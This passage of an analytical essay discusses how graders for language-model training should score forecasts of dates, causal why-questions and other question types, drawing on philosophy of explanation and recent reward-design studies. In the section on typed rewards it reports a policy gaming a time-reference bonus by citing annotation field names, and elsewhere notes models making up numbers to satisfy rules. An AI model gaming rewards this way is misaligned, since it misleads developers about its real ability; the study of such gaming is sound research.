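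That rule matters as much as the probabilities, because forecasting when a deal will be signed is different from forecasting when people will return to work. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting exercises, tells models to first identify the exact event, the source that will settle it and the date. It warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however good the reasoning.

A reply can easily list milestones instead of giving a date. If the question is "When will the strike end?", the reply "First the two sides have to resume talks, then a mediator will propose terms, and then the members will vote" gives only the order of events, which would be the same whether the strike ended next week or next year. Milestones help if the reply includes how long each is likely to take, or how the forecast should change if one slips. But they can also make a schedule seem more certain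 than it is. If each of four steps has an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is 41%.

Statisticians score a distribution over dates with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*s*) is the forecast chance that the event happens by time *s*, and it actually happens at time *t*, then:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − **1**[*t* ≤ *s*])² d*s*

The term **1**[*t* ≤ *s*] is 1 if the event has happened by *s* and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is therefore the Brier score for the yes/no question "Will it happen by *s*?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over every possible deadline. Here is a version with four weekly deadlines, for a strike that ends in week 3:

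| Forecast | By week 1 | By week 2 | By week 3 | By week 4 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably week 2 or 3 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.21 |
| No idea which week | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.06 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.38 |
| Certainly week 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

Like the Brier score, the CRPS is proper. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examines forecasters who care less about penalties that arrive later, which gives them a reason to report dates that are too early. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen in one year or in ten, and discounts future penalties at 10% a year. The forecaster minimises the discounted penalty by reporting a probability of about 71% for the earlier date.

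Events that haven't happened when scoring closes create a similar problem. If a developer drops them, the remaining events are disproportionately early, and training on those will teach a model to predict early dates. Statisticians call such cases censored. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) gives the example of three patients: one had an event at 5 years, one had an event at 10 years, and one left the study at 8 years without an event. The time of the third patient's event is unknown, but it is later than the first patient's, so a model can still learn from that comparison. Likewise, for a strike still going on after week 2, a grader can score the forecasts for the first two deadlines and leave out the rest.

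Language-model forecasters are usually asked narrower questions. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, observe that existing tests mostly use yes/no or multiple-choice questions. The training questions in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, ask whether an event will occur by a given time. Each answer gives one point on the curve *F*. A developer could learn more of the curve by asking about several deadlines, and could also check the answers for consistency, since the chance that a strike ends by June can't be lower than the chance it ends by May.

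Medical researchers have come closer to scoring whole curves. *EveryQuery* (2026), on a prediction model for hospital records, compares predicted curves with patients' outcomes at 16 points between 1 and 365 days. *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) trains a language model to write out a patient's risk over time. The model's calibration was competitive on three sets of patients, but it learned by imitating an established statistical model, so the method depends on having such a model.

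Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models 1,000 questions about future amounts, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. For each question, the models had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained it 79.1% of the time. If models are as overconfident about dates, a user who plans around the latest date in a model's range will find that the event happens after that date more often than the stated probability suggests.

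## Questions about causes

A timeline of the strike can be accurate to the day without explaining why the company dropped its plan to cut pensions. The company dropped the plan 16 days after the walkout, but the dates would be the same whether the reason was the walkout, a court ruling or a good year for the pension fund.

People ask about causes in several ways, which call for different types of answer. Suppose a forest has burned:

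| Question | General form | Answer type |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did the forest burn?" | Why did it happen? | A cause, or several |
| "Did lightning cause the fire?" | Does X cause Y? | Yes or no |
| "What would clearing the dead wood do?" | What would X do? | A change, compared with not doing X |
| "How much of the damage was due to the dead wood?" | How much of Y is due to X? | An amount with its unit, or a share |

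A grader can score the question about lightning like any other yes/no question, and the one about damage like any other numeric question. But whoever writes the reference answers needs evidence about causes, and ordinary statistics can mislead them. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. This happened because a larger share of the women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

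Suppose chemistry admits 60% of its applicants and history 20%, regardless of sex. Of 100 men, 80 apply to chemistry and 20 to history. Of 100 women, 20 apply to chemistry and 80 to history. The university admits 52 men and 28 women. The correct answer to "Do the departments favour men?" is "no", and the correct answer to "How much of the 24-point gap is due to favouritism?" is "none". A grader whose reference answers came from the totals would mark both replies wrong.

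### Bromberger's exceptions

"Why" questions are harder to specify, because theorists disagree about what kind of thing answers them. Sylvain Bromberger's theory of 1966, the first influential one, defined the answer by its logical relation to the question. Roughly, a why-question asks about an exception to a general rule, and the answer names the circumstance that made it an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory with the question of why a sample of gas expanded:

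1. Start with a general rule that is false, in this case "No gas expands".
2. Make it true by adding every exception after the word "unless". No gas expands unless its temperature rises at constant pressure, its pressure falls at constant temperature, or one of two mixed conditions holds. Bromberger calls the result an abnormic law.
3. Find the exception that applies. This sample's temperature rose while its pressure stayed constant.
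4. Check that the law and the exception together imply that the sample expanded, and that the rule without its exceptions would have implied the opposite.

The correct answer is the exception, "Its temperature rose while its pressure stayed constant." The answer doesn't include the fact that the sample is a gas, because both inferences in step 4 use that fact.

Bromberger wanted to exclude answers that imply a fact without explaining it. Suppose a pole is 40 feet high, and a taut 50-foot wire runs from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. The wire's length and position imply the pole's height, but they aren't why the pole is that high. Bromberger's theory rejects this answer because "No upright pole is 40 feet high unless it has such a wire" isn't a law.

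Paul Teller objected in 1974 that a bad answer can pass Bromberger's test after a small change. The changed answer is that *if* someone stretched a 50-foot wire from the top of the pole to the ground, it would touch the ground 30 feet from the pole. This is true of all upright 40-foot poles and no others, so it provides the law that Bromberger requires, but it explains the height no better than the real wire did. A grader that checked only whether a reply implies the fact would also accept bad answers like this one.

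### Contrast and relevance

Van Fraassen took the opposite approach and made almost everything depend on context. In his theory a why-question consists of three things:

- the topic, which is the fact to be explained
- the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives to it
- the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants.

Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer only to the second question. An answer must also give the kind of reason the asker wants. Suppose a father asks his son why the porch light is on. "The switch is closed and the electricity is reaching the bulb" sounds impudent if they are expecting company and the father wants to know the light's purpose. But if the two are rewiring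 the house and the father fears a short circuit, the same reply answers his question.

Van Fraassen's main example is paresis, a disease that develops in only some people with untreated syphilis. He supposes that nothing else distinguishes those who get it. A mother asks why her eldest son, the mayor, has paresis when her other sons don't. "He had untreated syphilis" is a good answer, because they didn't. In a second conversation, someone mentions that every member of the mayor's country club has a history of untreated syphilis, then asks why the mayor has paresis. The topic and the mayor's medical history are the same, but the contrast is now with the other members, so the question has no answer.

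On this theory, a direct answer states that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false and that some proposition *A* is true. The word "because" adds only that *A* is relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without limits on the relevance relation, almost anything could answer almost any why-question. Van Fraassen partly accepts this. He allows that a witch's spell can be relevant to why a piece of metal warped, if the asker wants to know what led up to it. He evaluates whether the answer is any good in a later step, which a grader also has to carry out.

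Other critics considered contrast unnecessary because "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" could be rewritten as "Why *P* and not *Q*?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mark Risjord's reply, in which Art, a vegan who is allergic to chocolate, eats only fruit for dessert. He chooses fruit over ice cream because he is a vegan, and over chocolate because of his allergy. But "Art ate only fruit" already implies that he ate neither ice cream nor chocolate, so the rewriting reduces both questions to "Why did Art eat only fruit?", even though they have different answers.

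A contrast can also make no sense. Elliott Sober's example is "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" Nothing could have made him one instead of the other, so the right reply is to correct the question.

### Causes, grounds and other reasons

Bradford Skow's view is much more restrictive. According to Pincock's (2017) review of Skow's book *Reasons Why*, the reasons why an event occurs are always causes or grounds of that event. A ground is a more basic fact that makes something the case without causing it. For example, a pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth because it is a metre long, but its length doesn't cause its period.

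Apparent counterexamples often cite a law of nature, which is neither a cause nor an event. Skow (2016), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, responds by distinguishing the reasons why an event occurred from the reasons why those are reasons. If I strike a match and it lights, the striking is a reason why it lit, and the laws of chemistry are reasons why striking it had that effect. Insa Lawler replies that such laws belong in the answer to why the event occurred. Their dispute affects whether a grader should require an answer to include how the cause produced its effect.

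Someone who asks "why" may not want a cause. Skow, in *Causal explanation*, discusses the answer that a heart beats in order to circulate blood, which is an effect of the beating. He also considers someone who can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children because 3 doesn't divide 23. Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, argues that the meaning of "why" doesn't require a causal or even a scientific answer. A cause is a sensible default for a question about an event, but someone who asks "Why did you leave early?" may want a justification, so the question writer should specify whether the answer should give a cause or a justification.

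### Is every causal answer partial?

Even if the asker clearly wants causes, there is an argument that nobody can ever give a complete answer:

1. An event's full causal history is unbounded.
2. A complete answer to "Why did it happen?" would state all of it.
3. So every answer that anyone gives is partial.

Most of the support for the claim that nobody can state every cause of an event comes from *Causal Explanation*, by the philosopher David Lewis. He describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which are also part of the crash's history, back to the birth of the driver's grandmother and beyond. An account of any chain of causes can also leave out intermediate links. Lewis thinks the only open question is whether such histories are infinite or just enormous. In either case, nobody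 could state one in full.

The premise that a complete answer would state the whole history comes from treating "why" like "who". Skow holds that just as a complete answer to "Who came to the party?" lists everyone who came, a complete answer to "Why did it happen?" must list all the causes. Lewis agrees that nothing less would be the whole truth, and concludes that why-questions inevitably get partial answers.

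One way to shorten the list is to require only what John Stuart Mill called the whole cause, a set of conditions sufficient for the event. Lewis objects that an event has many whole causes, one at each of many earlier times. The state of the road and the cars a second before the crash might be sufficient, but someone who wants to know why the driver was drunk would learn nothing from it. A sufficient set is complete in a sense, but Lewis doubts that this has anything to do with whether the asker has heard enough.

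Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, holds that a full explanation is out of reach but that a partial one can still succeed. His "ideal explanatory text" for an event contains all the causes, mechanisms and laws behind it, and it would be infinite if time had no beginning or were infinitely divisible. Scientists aim to be able to produce any part of this text on request, rather than to write all of it, and explanations vary by degree in how much of it they provide. On this view, a tester could measure a model's understanding of an event better by asking follow-up questions than by demanding an ever longer first reply.

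A continuum still needs a minimum standard. For Lewis, a statement explains an event if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis about the event's causes. Skow points out that "The window broke because there are no ghosts" then counts as an explanation, since it rules out every hypothesis that involves ghosts. A grader that gave credit for any partial answer would have to reward this statement.

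Van Fraassen rejects the premise that a complete answer states everything. He argues that a being who knew everything would have all the information needed to answer any particular why-question, but that this information isn't itself an answer, so our explanations aren't parts of a complete one that the being has. If the being had no interests, it would never ask why anything happened.

Lewis's treatment of contrast also weakens that premise. Asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, he answers that Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains would be the wrong answer, because it would also have helped cause a visit to any of the other places. A contrastive question therefore excludes the causes that the alternatives would have shared. A complete answer may still be enormous, since the invitation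 had causes too, but it no longer has to include the whole causal history.

The argument shows that nobody can state all the causes of an event. This would make every answer incomplete only if the asker wanted all of them, and completeness depends on what the asker needs. The same point helps with a difficulty for the partition theory. According to Shaheen, theorists routinely leave why-questions out of the theory because they can't say what a full answer would be. He argues that once context has fixed the contrast and the kind of reason, a why-question can have a partition like any other question, made up of the competing beliefs the asker could adopt about the reason.

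### A fire that needs lightning and dry wood

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a precise definition of explanation that takes account of what the asker already knows. They represent causes by equations, each of which fixes the value of one variable given the others. In one of their examples, a forest burns down only if two arsonists both drop matches. We can adapt it with four variables, each equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

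- *L*: lightning struck.
- *D*: the wood was dry.
- *A*: an arsonist used petrol.
- *F*: the forest burned.

The equation for the fire is:

*F* = 1 if (*L* = 1 and *D* = 1) or *A* = 1, and otherwise *F* = 0

Lightning starts a fire only if the wood is dry, while an arsonist's petrol burns the forest whether the wood is wet or dry. Suppose that lightning struck (*L* = 1), the wood was dry (*D* = 1) and there was no arsonist (*A* = 0). To answer "What would have happened without the lightning?", we set *L* to 0, leave *D* and *A* as they were and calculate *F* again. There is no fire, which Halpern and Pearl write as [*L* ← 0](*F* = 0).

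Setting a variable is different from learning its value. Someone who knows the forest burned and learns that there was no lightning will conclude that an arsonist started the fire. Someone who asks what would have happened without the lightning should still assume there was no arsonist, and conclude that the forest would have survived. A reply can confuse setting with learning and still have the right form.

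| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Did lightning cause the fire?" | Set *L* to 0, and *F* becomes 0 | Yes |
| "What would clearing the dry wood have done?" | Set *D* to 0, and *F* becomes 0 | Prevented the fire |
| "How much of the damage was due to the lightning?" | Without it, none | All of it |
| "How much of the damage was due to the dry wood?" | Without it, none | All of it |

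The two shares add up to 200%, which is consistent because each compares the real fire with a different alternative. An asker who expects them to add up to 100% is making a false assumption. If either cause had been enough alone, removing one would have saved nothing, and both shares would be zero. Halpern and Pearl would still count each as a cause, because each would have made the difference without the other. "How much less would have burned without the lightning?" is a better question for a test because it states the comparison.

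The "why" question also depends on what the asker knows. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, a statement explains the fire to someone if it meets four conditions:

1. The person already knows that the fire happened.
2. In every situation they consider possible, if the statement is true, it is enough to count as a cause of the fire.
3. No part of the statement would do by itself.
4. As far as they know, the statement could be true or false.

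Suppose the asker knows only that the forest burned, and considers four situations possible:

| Situation | Lightning | Dry wood | Arsonist | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | 15% |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 5% |

"Lightning struck dry wood" meets all the conditions. "Lightning struck" doesn't, because in situation 2 the lightning hit damp wood and the arsonist burned the forest. This is a partial explanation, and its "goodness", the probability that it is a cause given that it is true, is 60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 0.8. For "The wood was dry", the goodness is 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 0.75. "There was an arsonist" is false but also meets all four conditions, because they concern only whether it would explain the fire *if* it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that a truth requirement is easy to add, and a grader would have to add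 one.

The complete answer changes with what the asker knows:

| The asker already knows | Complete answer |
|---|---|
| Only that the forest burned | "Lightning struck dry wood" |
| That the wood was dry | "Lightning struck" |
| That lightning struck | "The wood was dry" |
| Both, but not how they are connected | How lightning sets dry wood alight |

All of these answers are short, even though the fire has a long history. The definition doesn't guarantee that every event has a complete explanation. In another of Halpern and Pearl's examples, a television has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty tube can cause this, and that the picture sometimes disappears for no known reason. "The tube is faulty" is then only a partial explanation, though a good one if two faults are unlikely to occur at once.

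High goodness also doesn't make a partial explanation useful. If the asker thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned without oxygen, "There was oxygen" becomes a very good partial explanation of the fire. But it has little explanatory power, because learning about the oxygen beforehand would hardly have made a fire seem more likely.

### What a grader can check

A grader can turn these theories into four checks. Suppose the question is "Why did this bridge fall when the identical one upstream didn't?" An inquiry found that a corroded steel pin had snapped under a lorry. Similar lorries used both bridges, but engineers had recently replaced the pins in the upstream one.

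| Check | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply address the contrast? | "Its pins were older than those upstream" | "A lorry was crossing it" |
| Is the cause real? | "A corroded pin snapped" | "The foundations had shifted" |
| Does it state the link? | "Without that pin, the others couldn't carry the deck" | "It suffered a structural failure" |
| Does it consider rival causes? | "Divers found the foundations sound" | "It could have been corrosion, overloading or a flood" |

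One simple test, suggested by the Melbourne example, is whether the cause given in the reply was also present in the alternative. The lorry was a real cause of the collapse, but similar lorries crossed the other bridge safely. Peter Lipton's version requires a causal difference, meaning a cause of the event with no counterpart in the history of the alternative. The question writer should state this alternative, or contrast, in the question. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), in James Woodward's influential theory the only role of context is to set the contrast class, and once that is fixed, the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on who is talking to whom. If that were right, grading would be much easier, but in the fire example two askers with the same contrast in mind needed different answers.

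The grader has to check that the reply names a real cause, meaning that the event happened and contributed to the effect. An inquiry's report can settle both points. Without one, the grader can judge only whether the reply is plausible. Testing contribution by asking whether the effect would have happened anyway sometimes gives the wrong result. Skow imagines breaking a window with a bat while hidden accomplices wait to break it in the same way if he doesn't. His blow broke the window, even though the window would have broken without it.

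Whether a reply needs to explain how the cause worked depends on what the asker already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows his job needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who knows the danger of asbestos needs to hear about his job. A rubric for replies to the general public should usually require both facts.

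Naming a cause doesn't supply a causal link. Halpern and Pearl observe that people often "explain" puzzling events by naming an unknown cause, as when they invoke gods or medical terms for clusters of symptoms. Saying that the bridge "suffered a structural failure" does much the same. Links also vary in depth. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth by the range of changes over which a generalisation continues to hold, and argue that Lewis has no adequate account of it. "Corroded pins snap" is shallow compared with a formula for the load a pin can bear at each stage of corrosion, which the engineer could also use to decide which other bridges to close.

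A good answer to a causal question gives evidence against the main rival causes. Listing possible causes is much easier, and the list will often include the right one. Halpern and Pearl decided not to allow "either this or that" as an explanation, partly because a list could then keep growing and still count as an explanation until it included every possible cause. A grader should likewise give little credit to a reply that names the corroded pin as one of six possibilities, unless it says which is most likely and why.

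Van Fraassen suggests comparing answers by how far they favour the topic over its alternatives. Suppose ten outcomes, including the one that happened, each have a probability of 9.9%, and 990 others share the remaining 1%. An answer that lowers the probability of the actual outcome to 9% but leaves every other outcome at about 0.1% strongly favours the actual outcome, which no longer has nine equally likely alternatives. A grader that checked only whether the cause made the event more likely would reject that answer. Van Fraassen also prefers an answer that makes rival answers irrelevant. In the admissions case, once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex adds nothing to our explanation of why the university rejected her.

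Lewis lists seven ways an explanation can fall short, and these checks can't catch some of them, because they depend on facts outside the reply. The asker may already know everything in the reply, or may hold a false belief that it doesn't correct. The answerer may have named the right cause by luck. A grader can't detect a lucky guess from one reply, but it can ask the model for its evidence, or ask the same question about a bridge that fell for a different reason.

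Finally, a grader must be able to accept "there was no reason" as an answer. Railton describes a herbicide that leaves a milkweed plant with a 5% chance of surviving for 24 hours. If one plant survives, he would explain that it had this small chance and happened to live. If the process is truly random, nothing explains why that plant survived rather than another in the same state. A rubric that always requires a cause would mark the correct answer to that question wrong and reward a model for inventing a cause.

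## Rewards that score each kind of question differently

Yes/no questions, amounts, dates and causes need different checks. A developer who trains one model on all of them must decide whether the grader should take the kind of question into account. The case for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Different kinds of question have different complete answers.
2. A grader that ignores the kind of question will therefore give credit to some incomplete replies.
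3. Training makes replies that earn credit more common.
4. A grader that uses the kind of question would give incomplete replies less credit, without making worse mistakes of its own.
5. So the score should depend on the kind of question.

Premise 4 is needed because a flaw in one grader doesn't justify adopting another that works no better.

### Objections

Many questions combine more than one kind. "How much did the company cut its emissions, and what did it do to achieve that?" calls for an amount and a list of measures. A grader can split the question and score each part, but the designer must choose how to combine the scores. If the grader averages them, reply A, which lists the heat pumps and depots, gets half marks. If it multiplies them, both reply A and a reply that gives only the amount get zero. Averaging makes sense when each part is useful to the asker without the other.

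Designers can also assign a question to the wrong type. In *SurgQ-VLM*, Makwana and Mantravadi (2026) trained a model to answer 18 kinds of question about videos of gallbladder operations, which they sorted into five types. They put "What is the active instrument 13 seconds into this clip?" in a type for answers that combine content with timing, although the answer is just the name of an instrument. They scored "Walk me through the sequence of actions in this clip" as an unordered set, so a reply with the right actions in the wrong order gets full marks. The type should depend on what the asker needs to know, and a grader needs a fallback for unclear cases. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a classifier that chooses a general category when the type of task is unclear.

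Rubrics can capture something that an overall mark misses, even when they score worse on their own. On RewardBench v2, which tests whether a grader prefers the better reply, Weng and colleagues got a score of 80.0 from a judge that gave each reply one overall mark, 77.0 from the same judge with a rubric for each prompt, and 84.7 from combining the two. The lower score for rubrics alone gives some support to the objection that a grader may not need to be told the question type, since any capable language model can infer that "how much" calls for an amount.

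General judges are also improving. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 21,000 human preferences to train judges that write a critique before scoring a reply. These beat earlier judges of the same design by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly sort their questions by subject or skill, such as coding or safety, so the results don't show how often a judge detects a missing amount. If a judge does infer the type of question and score accordingly, it already scores each kind differently, but the developer can't see or correct the inference.

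The learning algorithm compares replies to the same question, so giving reply A some credit is harmful mainly when the policy never produces a reply like B or the grader scores B lower than A.

Finally, a policy can game the scoring rules for a particular question type, for example by making up a number when the question asks for one. Whether grading by question type is an improvement therefore depends on how the developer builds it.

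### A general judge told to reward completeness

The simplest design is to tell a judge that complete answers are better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had models judge their own replies with a prompt that awards up to five points, one for each step:

| Point | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete |
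| 2 | It covers much of the question but "does not completely resolve the query or provide a direct answer" |
| 3 | It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way |
| 4 | It answers directly and comprehensively, and is well organised |
| 5 | It fits the question perfectly, with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous |

A reply with no direct answer can earn two points out of five under this prompt. Reply B would probably get four or five points and reply A one or two, which is the right order. But "I don't know" would probably get none. Training favoured the highest-scoring of several replies over one of the lowest-scoring, so if none of them gave an amount, the model could learn to prefer reply A to an honest "I don't know".

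The generic list that Gunjal and colleagues found less effective than question-specific rubrics has a similar weakness. Its four equally weighted criteria require a reply to be accurate, answer all essential parts of the question in enough detail, be concise, and meet the user's practical needs. If reply A is true, it earns half the total marks just for being accurate and concise.

The criterion "fully answers the question" also leaves the judge to work out what a full answer would contain. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, call such criteria presupposing, and call criteria that state the required content, such as "states that emissions fell by 18%", constitutive. They compared four judge models with a fifth and found average chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. The second figure comes from only 59 cases, but agreement was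 higher on constitutive criteria for all four judges.

### Fixed rules chosen by type

Makwana and Mantravadi put the type directly into the reward. Their model watches a 30-second clip and answers a question about it. It first learned from example answers and then from reinforcement learning, with a different formula for the correctness of each type of answer:

| Type | Example | Score for correctness |
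|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Is the grasper used at any point in this clip?" | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Classification | "Which phase of the cholecystectomy procedure is shown here?" | 1 if at least half of the reference answer's content words appear, otherwise 0 |
| Set of labels | "What instruments are active at any point in this clip?" | F1, a combination of precision and recall |
| Count | "How many distinct surgical actions occur in this clip?" | 1 − (error ÷ true count), but never below 0 |
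| Content with timing | "How many seconds into the clip does the surgical phase change?" | 0.1 × (*k* + *t*) + 0.8 × *k* × *t* |

In the last formula, *k* is the share of the reference answer's keywords that appear in the reply, and *t* is the accuracy of the reply's times, allowing errors of up to two seconds.

If the model counts two actions when there were three, it scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, while an answer of zero scores 0. If it names only the grasper when the surgeon used a grasper and a specimen bag, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. For a question about timing, the right content with the wrong time scores 0.1 × (1 + 0) + 0 = 0.1, and an answer scores 1 only if both are right. Multiplying the content score *k* by the time score *t* prevents a fluent description of the event from making up for a wrong time.

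The classification rule is much looser. Two of the phases, "gallbladder dissection" and "gallbladder packaging", share half their words, so a reply that names the wrong one can get full marks.

Reinforcement learning raised keyword accuracy on 21,840 test questions from 75.4% to 77.9%. Keyword accuracy is the share of the reference answers' keywords that appear in the replies. A version that used one pass-or-fail keyword rule for every question type reached 75.9%, so Makwana and Mantravadi attribute 2.0 of the 2.5 points to scoring each type differently. They report that under the single rule, all the replies in a group received the same score in about 70% of groups, and the model could learn nothing from those groups.

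The gains were uneven. The table gives per cent scores on the measure used for each type:

| Type | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Classification | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Set of labels (F1) | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| Count (exactly right) | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| Content with timing (keywords) | 69.0 | 74.1 |

Yes/no and classification questions, whose typed rules were also pass-or-fail, didn't improve. The gain on counting questions is within sampling error, since there were only 542 of them. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points on yes/no questions about whether the action changes during the clip. Makwana and Mantravadi blame a separate bonus for step-by-step reasoning, which suits short answers poorly. The large gain on questions about timing came mostly from better content. The biggest part, 8.2 points, was on the question of which instrument is active at a given second,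 and the answers to that question contain no times.

The typed formulas seem to have needed the reward's other terms to produce most of the 2.0-point gain. These smaller terms covered length, references to time and the format of the reasoning. When the researchers kept the typed formulas but removed all these terms, accuracy was 76.0%, almost the same as with one rule for every type. Removing only the length penalty had the same effect. The researchers trained the full version three times, with almost identical results, but every other figure comes from a single run.

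The small bonus for time references shows how a policy can game a typed rule. On questions about timing, the model earned it by mentioning a numbered second or frame in its reasoning and by using words such as "before" or "transition", even if it got the time wrong. In a pilot run, the model began to collect the bonus by citing field names from the annotation files that the researchers had used to write the reference answers. They cut the weight of the bonus from 0.2 to 0.05, and another part of the reward penalised such phrases. The researchers meant the bonus to encourage the model to use evidence about time, but it rewarded text that merely looked like such evidence. The correctness formula was much harder to exploit because the model had to match a reference time.

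Fixed rules also need answers in a form they can check. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed real examination questions and found that only 60.3% of mathematics questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across subjects such as medicine, law and economics, the figure was 45.4%. A judge can often compare the remaining replies with an expert's answer. Two large models agreed closely on this task, scoring above 0.86 on the same scale of agreement.

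Partial credit helps only if it measures how close an answer is to being correct. Su and colleagues also tried rewarding a model for the overlap between its words and those of the reference answer. This training slightly lowered its accuracy in mathematics, from 43.4% to 41.7%. When the reward instead depended on whether the reply contained the reference answer, accuracy rose to 57.2%.

### Rubrics written for each question

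A rubric can include both values that a rule can check and qualities that need a judge. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call explicit, a judge marks each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted average:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between questions with long and short rubrics.

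One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical amount). The others cover points such as the patient's data and the danger of correcting the acidosis too fast. In training, each essential criterion has a weight of 1, each important one 0.7, each optional one 0.3 and each pitfall to avoid 0.9, so the weights for this question add up to 5.3.

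The reply "About 150 mEq" meets one criterion and scores 1 ÷ 5.3 = 0.19. A reply that applies the formula and explains the patient's condition and the risks, but never recommends a dose, scores at least 3.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.68. A doctor would want the explanation too, but the second reply scores higher without answering the question, which was how much to give.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10. A sensible judge could then penalise the missing dose heavily, although their prompt doesn't include that instruction. The source of the criteria also matters. On 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, a model trained on overall marks without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score rose to 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote without seeing a reference answer, and to 35.9% with rubrics based on a reference answer. Rubrics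 written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed how the reward is calculated so that extra detail can't make up for a missing answer. The reward is zero if a reply fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. The reply without a dose would earn nothing, but so would "About 150 mEq", because the bicarbonate rubric also treats the formula as essential. For the rule to work, designers have to reserve the label "essential" for what the question asks.

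They also sent different criteria to different graders. If a criterion concerns a value such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the reply and a fixed rule compares it with the reference. A judge grades the other criteria. Their questions are about images, but neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the reply with it. The extractor isn't given the reference value either.

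To test these precautions, the researchers constructed 250 replies that contained an analysis but no final answer, and measured how often the grader wrongly gave credit:

| Set-up | Credit wrongly given |
|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5% |
| Grader can also see the image | 14.1% |
| No fixed rules | 15.1% |
| Extractor can also see the reference value | 15.7% |

The grader was about 95% accurate on ordinary replies in all four set-ups, so a developer who tested it only on those replies would have missed the difference between them. Even the best set-up gave credit for a missing answer about one time in nine.

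Yu and colleagues then trained models on each of three sets of questions. Models trained with the new rewards averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models trained with a rule that checked only the final answer. They chose each model's best checkpoint by its scores on the same benchmarks, so all six averages are probably slightly too high.

Weng and colleagues divide the work in a similar way for prompts that have no reference answer. Before training, one model gives each prompt a coarse task label, and another uses the label to write a rubric. A third turns explicit requirements, such as a word limit, into short programs that check the reply. The reward is a weighted average of the rubric score, the share of these checks the reply passes, and a judge's overall mark. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on three benchmarks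 rose from 40.3 to 47.2 with rubrics alone, to 47.8 with the overall mark added, and to 49.9 with the programs as well.

That experiment doesn't show how much the task label contributed, because every rubric used one. Without a reference answer, a program can check that a reply to the emissions question contains a percentage, but not whether it is right.

### Specific rubrics need specific questions

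Nobody can write precise criteria for a vague question, and Zhang and colleagues found that this limits reinforcement learning with rubrics. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult everyday prompts, their model's score fell from 71.0 to 68.6 after reinforcement learning with rubrics for the original, open-ended questions.

Rewriting the questions to remedy this can go wrong. One user had asked "how much testosterone level are safe in mens". A simple rewrite changed this to a question about the upper limit of the normal range for men aged 20 to 50 according to a 2018 Endocrine Society guideline. The rubric's six criteria included a particular figure and an attribution to the guideline. All four sampled replies failed every criterion, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric.

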